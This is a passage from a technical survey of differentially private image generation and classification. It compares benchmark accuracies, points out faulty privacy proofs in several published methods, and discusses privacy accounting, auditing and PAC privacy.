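| 8 | 96.6% | 97.0% | 90.6% |

Like DP-MERF, the method works at small ε because it only measures averages over many images. CLIP's features already separate cats from dogs, so rough averages are enough.

These scores are weak evidence of how much the private pictures contributed. CLIP alone gets 96.2% on CIFAR-10, so the private data may have added less than a point. The Camelyon result is stronger evidence, because few web images show lymph nodes. On that dataset, the codes gave 93.1% at ε = 10, compared with 91.1% for the best earlier private method and 95.7% without privacy. On CIFAR-100 they gave 80.5% at ε = 8, slightly below the 81.8% of direct training. Zhou and colleagues tuned the number of clusters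 and the clipping limits on the private data without counting this towards ε.

Turning the codes into pictures lowers accuracy by six to seven points, while reducing ε from 8 to 1 lowers it by less than one. But the smaller budget makes the pictures much harder to recognise. All ten of the sample boats that Zhou and colleagues show at ε = 8 are recognisable, while at ε = 1 only three are, and the rest are abstract shapes. Their 50-layer network may have lost so little accuracy because it had already been trained on ImageNet, which includes pictures of boats.

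For the same reason, the 90.6% for synthetic pictures isn't directly comparable with DPImageBench's 78.4%. Other papers also start from a classifier pretrained on ImageNet. *Protecting Sensitive Data in Image Synthesis via PAC-Private Adaptation for Diffusion Models* (2026) does so for satellite and blood-cell pictures, though it guarantees PAC privacy rather than differential privacy. It chooses the number of training steps on separate validation pictures, which is better practice than using the test set.

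### Larger pictures, rare cases and other tasks

Accuracy falls quickly as pictures get larger. Gong and colleagues generated CelebA faces at three sizes with ε = 10:

| Method | 32 × 32 | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-FETA (no public images) | 94.2% | 82.6% | 69.3% |
| PrivImage | 92.0% | 91.3% | 61.2% |
| DP-LDM | 92.4% | 90.2% | 83.6% |
| Private Evolution | 74.2% | 70.2% | 68.9% |
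| Average of all methods | 84.0% | 76.6% | 65.6% |

At 128 by 128 pixels, average accuracy is only about four points higher than giving every face the same label would achieve. DP-LDM keeps its accuracy best, probably because it works on compressed images. Private Evolution loses little accuracy because it involves no training, but it starts from a lower score. Gong and colleagues kept the generators at their default size and say that larger ones might do better.

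*Synthesize Privacy-Preserving High-Resolution Images via Private Textual Intermediaries* works with text instead of pixels. A public model describes each private picture in words, a version of Private Evolution produces new descriptions, and an image generator turns those into images. On bedroom photographs, the method reached an FID of 26.71 at ε = 1. FID doesn't measure classification accuracy, so a classifier trained on these synthetic images might still do badly.

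Average accuracy can also hide the loss of unusual pictures. At ε = 10, DP-FETA and PDP-Diffusion score 94.2% and 94.0% on CelebA, but Gong and colleagues found that 17% of real faces had a similar generated face with DP-FETA, compared with 61% with PDP-Diffusion. A classifier that only tells men from women doesn't need the missing faces, but a researcher studying an uncommon feature would need them. Similarly, a generator could leave a rare disease out of a hospital's synthetic X-rays with little effect on the overall score.

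DPImageBench tests only classification, where each picture has one label and the owner can generate pictures of a chosen category. Training a pedestrian detector also requires a box around every pedestrian in every synthetic picture, and training a program to outline tumours requires exact borders. The owner could run a public detector on the synthetic pictures to draw the boxes without weakening the privacy guarantee. But a program trained on those boxes would learn the public detector's mistakes, and there may be no good public detector for tumours.

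## When does a stated guarantee fail or mean less than it seems?

The accuracy of a private classifier or generator means little unless the ε reported beside it is correct. Several published values rest on faulty proofs. Others have sound proofs, but the researchers also used the private images in ways the proofs do not cover. Even a correct ε can mean less protection than readers expect, especially at the values of 8 or 10 common in work on images.

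### Noise that the training program can subtract

A diffusion model learns by removing noise from pictures. *dp-promise* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2024) splits training into two phases in order to count that noise towards privacy. The first phase uses only the noisiest versions of the private pictures and trains in the ordinary way, with no clipping and no noise on the gradients. The second phase uses the clearer versions and DP-SGD. On four image collections, the paper reports scores 5% to 99% better than those of earlier methods at the same stated ε.

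To make a noisy picture, the program computes

x_t = √α · x + √(1 − α) · z,

where x is the original with pixel values from −1 to 1, z is random noise, and α shrinks towards 0 as the noise grows. The proof treats x_t as the output of a Gaussian mechanism and the rest of the first phase as post-processing. That would be correct if the program used only x_t. But the network's task is to guess z, and the program has to compare the guess with the real z to correct the network.

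In an appendix to DPImageBench, Gong and colleagues point out that the noisy image x_t and the noise z together reveal the original image, because x = (x_t − √(1 − α) · z)/√α. For example, if a pixel has the value 0.5, α is 0.0004 and the noise is 1.3, the noisy value is about 1.3097, which looks like pure noise. Subtracting the known noise, scaled by √(1 − α), leaves 0.01, and dividing that by √α = 0.02 recovers 0.5. Gong and colleagues concluded that dp-promise violates differential privacy and left it out of their benchmark.

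This formula cannot be used to attack the finished model, because nobody publishes z. But each update to the network depends on both x_t and z, and nothing limits how much one picture can change the update. If the network had a single layer and trained on one picture, anyone who knew α and saw the parameters before and after an update could solve for x_t and z, and so recover the picture. Large networks and batches make this far harder, but the proof gives no bound on how much harder.

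Wang, Pang and colleagues noticed that labels could leak in the same way. They withheld labels from the first phase because gradients without added noise could carry label information into the model. They do not appear to have published a reply to the criticism.

*Leveraging Programmatically Generated Synthetic Data for Differentially Private Diffusion Training* (2024) trains the noisiest and clearest stages on images that a program draws by rule. Those stages use no private pictures, so the privacy budget is spent only on the middle one. *Privacy Accounting for Empirical Denoisers* (2026) does count diffusion noise towards privacy, but during generation rather than training. It replaces the neural network, whose sensitivity is generally too hard to calculate, with a formula that estimates the clean picture from clipped training pictures. The privacy loss rises steeply in the steps where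 the content of the picture takes shape.

### Random answers taken from the private pictures

DPGEN, a 2022 diffusion method, relies on randomised response, a technique for asking sensitive survey questions. Each person gives the true answer with probability e^ε/(e^ε + k − 1), where k is the number of possible answers, and otherwise picks one of the others at random. This is private because every answer is possible whatever the truth is.

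Dockhorn and colleagues showed that DPGEN's guarantee fails because the method takes its possible outputs from the private images themselves. Suppose the private dataset consists of images A, B and C, and ε = 1. For each image, DPGEN keeps the original with a probability of 58% and otherwise picks one of the other two. If A appears in the result, A must have been in the dataset, because a dataset with D in its place could never produce A. Differential privacy with any finite ε rules out a result that is possible for one dataset and impossible for its neighbour.

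Dockhorn and colleagues found two further errors in DPGEN's privacy accounting. For each picture, DPGEN shortens the list to the most similar private pictures, and the accounting omits what this reveals about them. It also omits the noisy copy of the original picture that the network receives. Dockhorn and colleagues checked DPGEN's published code and found that it draws its answers from the private pictures, as the paper describes. A list fixed in advance would repair the main error, but it is hard to write a short list of pictures that suits an unknown collection.

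Wang, Pang and colleagues left DPGEN out of their comparison because of its faulty privacy analysis. *PAC Privacy Preserving Diffusion Models* (2023) still cited it as a way to generate privacy-protective images.

### A record accuracy without a valid proof

In July 2026, Rao, Hawkins and colleagues reported 82.96% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 without public images, in *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers*. De and colleagues had reached 56.4% with DP-SGD. The new method is meant to give a narrower guarantee, which protects the images but treats their labels as public. Rao and colleagues give the example of chest X-rays whose diagnoses are already in public health registries. But the diagnosis is probably what most patients most want to hide.

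At each step, the method works as follows:

1. The network turns each picture in a batch into ten probabilities, one per category.
2. The program draws ten new probabilities at random from a Dirichlet distribution, whose shape depends on the network's own ten.
3. It computes the loss from the random probability of the correct category.
4. It changes the network's parameters to reduce the loss.

The ten probabilities add up to 1, so a picture can change them only by a limited amount, whatever network is used. Rao and colleagues therefore skip clipping, which halves the training time compared with DP-SGD. They argue that the fourth step uses only the random probabilities and the public labels, which would make it post-processing.

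The fourth step also uses the raw picture. To change a parameter, the program must calculate how that parameter affects the network's output for this picture. In a network with one layer, the update for each category is the picture's pixel values multiplied by a single number, so an update from one picture contains a scaled copy of it. The algorithm publishes the effect of such updates without clipping or adding noise to them. GS-WGAN could add noise to only one part of its gradient because the other part came from generated pictures, but here both parts depend on private pictures.

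Batch normalisation adds a second gap. Rao and colleagues use it, so each picture affects the probabilities of the others in its batch, but their bound covers only its effect on its own probabilities. They also prove that, on average, the randomness only rescales a picture's gradient. They present this as a strength, but it also means that the average update points the same way as in ordinary training on the raw picture.

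The 82.96% is therefore the accuracy of a classifier with no proven ε and doesn't belong in a ranking of private methods. The same applies to the MNIST results, where accuracy was 99.28% at a stated ε of 0.5 and 99.51% without added randomness. Clipping and noising the gradients would repair the proof, but the method would then be close to DP-SGD and probably lose most of its advantage.

### What the accounting leaves out

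A section of *Differential Privacy Meets Invariant Statistics* (2025) describes ways to lower the stated ε without adding noise. It calls them a "perverse guide" and warns that companies that both collect and use the data may be tempted by them. Some are legitimate if the company discloses them. For example, Fan's ε of 0.5 for pixelized photographs is small mainly because the guarantee covers only 16 pixels.

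A stated ε often leaves out the privacy loss from tuning, or choosing a method's settings. According to Gong and colleagues, methods for generating private images overlook this loss, and their own benchmark does too, though they tried to limit the effect by keeping each method's default settings. Suppose a hospital trains a generator with 20 different settings at ε = 1 each, scores the results on its private X-rays and publishes the best. Under the simple composition rule, the 20 runs together have ε = 20. Publishing only the best result reveals less than publishing all 20, but it can reveal more than a single run would, because one X-ray may decide which setting scores highest. The hospital could avoid this problem by choosing the settings on a public collection, but they may then fit its own X-rays less well.

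A larger δ can also make ε look smaller. The usual upper limit on δ is 1/N for N pictures, and Gong and colleagues use the stricter 1/(N log N). Rao and colleagues use δ = 10⁻⁵ for every collection. This is within the usual limit for their 73,257 house-number pictures, where 1/N is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, but it would exceed the limit for CelebA's 202,599 faces.

A single DP-SGD run satisfies the definition for many pairs of ε and δ, and a smaller δ goes with a larger ε. If the noise behaves like that of a single Gaussian release, a run with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵ has ε of about 9.6 at δ = 10⁻⁷. The ε values of two methods are therefore directly comparable only at the same δ.

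A third omission is how the program picks its batches. The usual accounting assumes Poisson sampling, in which the program decides independently for each picture whether to include it in each batch. Many programs instead shuffle the collection and split it into equal batches, which is easier for the hardware. With batches of 1% of the collection, Poisson sampling leaves a given picture out of a pass of 100 batches 37% of the time. After shuffling, the picture takes part exactly once in every pass, so an attacker has less doubt about whether it had an effect. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations* found that the true privacy loss can differ substantially from the stated one. Dockhorn and colleagues used Poisson sampling, so their generator avoids this problem.

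### Testing a guarantee by attacking it

An audit can catch some of these errors. The tester trains many models, half with a planted picture and half without it, and then runs an attack that tries to tell the two kinds apart. If the attack flags a share p of the models trained with the picture and a share q of the others, then ε must be at least ln((p − δ)/q). Suppose it flags 300 of 1,000 models trained with the picture and 5 of 1,000 trained without it. If δ is negligible, the estimated lower bound is ln(0.3/0.005), or about 4.1. If the researchers had stated ε = 1, their proof or their program almost certainly contains a mistake.

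An audit that finds no violation proves much less than one that does, because a better attack might have found one. The number of runs also limits what an audit can detect. If an attack makes no mistakes in 1,000 runs with a given image and 1,000 without it, the tester can be 95% confident only that the false-alarm rate is below 0.3%, so the audit cannot show that ε exceeds about 5.8.

Published audits of private image generators seem to be rare, and the time needed for repeated training is a likely reason. At the 20.5 hours that Gong and colleagues measured for DPDM on CIFAR-10, 2,000 training runs would take more than four years. Pradhan and colleagues were able to train 2,500 models per estimate because they trained only the last layer of a classifier. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski proposed a method that needs only one run. The tester flips a coin for each of many pictures to decide whether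 to include it in the training data, then uses the finished model to guess the flips. This takes much less computing but usually gives a looser estimate of ε.

Generators are also harder to attack when the owner publishes only the synthetic images and not the model. A picture planted in the training data may measurably change the model's parameters yet leave hardly any trace in 60,000 synthetic images. An audit that uses only those images then finds little. This is good news for the people in the collection, but it is a poor test of whether the privacy proof is correct.

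### What a budget of 8 or 10 protects

The definition alone allows an attacker who starts out undecided about whether a picture is in the collection to become 99.97% sure at ε = 8. The limit is lower for DP-SGD, because many small noisy steps behave much like one release with Gaussian noise. Gaussian differential privacy, the accounting method that Wang, Pang and colleagues use, describes such a release by a single number μ, the distance between the results with and without the picture, measured in standard deviations of the noise. Their conversion formula gives the following limits for an attacker who knows every other picture and sees every training step.

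| ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | μ | Highest accuracy of an undecided attacker | Members identified at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 55% | 2% |
| 8 | 1.67 | 80% | 25% |
| 10 | 2.0 | 84% | 37% |

At ε = 8, a strong attacker could identify a quarter of the training examples while wrongly flagging 1% of examples not used in training. Modi and colleagues report that strong testers measure a privacy loss close to the theoretical ε, but attackers who see only the finished model usually do much worse.

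Rebuilding a training picture is much harder than detecting that it was in the training set. In 2022, Balle, Cherubin and Hayes studied an attacker who knows every training picture except one and has the finished classifier's parameters. They trained a second network to reconstruct the missing picture from those parameters, and it worked on MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers trained without differential privacy. They found that differential privacy could stop the attack at noise levels that hardly reduced accuracy. In 2023, Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle derived a limit on how often any such attack can succeed against DP-SGD, and built an attack that comes close to it. Two training runs with the same ε can have quite different limits, depending on the noise and the batches.

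The definition of differential privacy suggests why reconstruction fails. Suppose an attacker who has not seen the release has a one in a billion chance of guessing a patient's X-ray closely enough to count as a copy. At ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the release can raise this chance to at most about 13 in a million, and most of that comes from δ. People who defend budgets of 8 or 10 can therefore say that these budgets prevent what the public fears most, a generator that reproduces someone's photograph.

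The defence against reconstruction works only when the attacker starts with very little information. At ε = 8, the guarantee does not prevent someone who already has a patient's X-ray from determining fairly confidently whether it was in a collection of cancer patients. Similarly, it does not prevent an attacker who has narrowed the possibilities to two candidates from choosing between them fairly confidently. For a patient with four X-rays, the group rule weakens the guarantee so much that it no longer protects against reconstruction either.

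An ε of 8 or 10 is probably enough for a collection of unrelated photographs, one per person, whose owner mainly wants to prevent copying. It is a poor choice when a person's presence in the collection must itself stay secret, as in many medical collections. In both cases, the protection depends on the proof being correct.

### PAC privacy

PAC ("probably approximately correct") privacy, which Xiao and Devadas proposed in 2023, gives an average-case guarantee instead of a worst-case one. It assumes that the private data are a random draw from a distribution the owner can sample, such as a random half of a large pool of pictures. The owner runs the procedure on many such draws, measures how much the results vary and adds noise in proportion to that variation. The owner can therefore protect procedures whose sensitivity nobody can calculate, without clipping every gradient.

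PAC privacy limits how much an attacker who knows the data distribution can improve on a guess made without the release. Its budget is a bound on mutual information, which measures how much an observer learns about the private data from the release on average. Because this budget is not an ε, comparing the accuracy of a PAC-private model with that of a model trained by DP-SGD requires a common scale. One option is to match the attacker's highest possible success rate. For an attacker who starts with even odds, ε = 1 limits that rate to 73%, as does a mutual information of about 0.11 nats (units based on natural logarithms).

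A PAC guarantee and a differential privacy guarantee can limit an attacker to the same success rate but differ in whom they protect. Suppose each of 1,000 patients has an even chance of being in a release, and the release reveals with certainty whether one patient with a rare deformity is included but nothing about the others. An attacker who targets a random patient is right 50.05% of the time, so a PAC guarantee calculated for a random patient would look excellent. Differential privacy would rule out this release at any reasonable ε and δ, because its bound has to hold for every patient.

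In October 2026, *Protecting Sensitive Data in Image Synthesis via PAC-Private Adaptation for Diffusion Models* applied PAC privacy to diffusion models that generate satellite and blood-cell images. Any gain in accuracy over DP-SGD at a matched attack success rate would come at least partly from PAC privacy's weaker, average-case guarantee. That average may describe nearly every patient well when their blood cells look much alike, but it is least reliable for a patient whose cells look unlike anyone else's.
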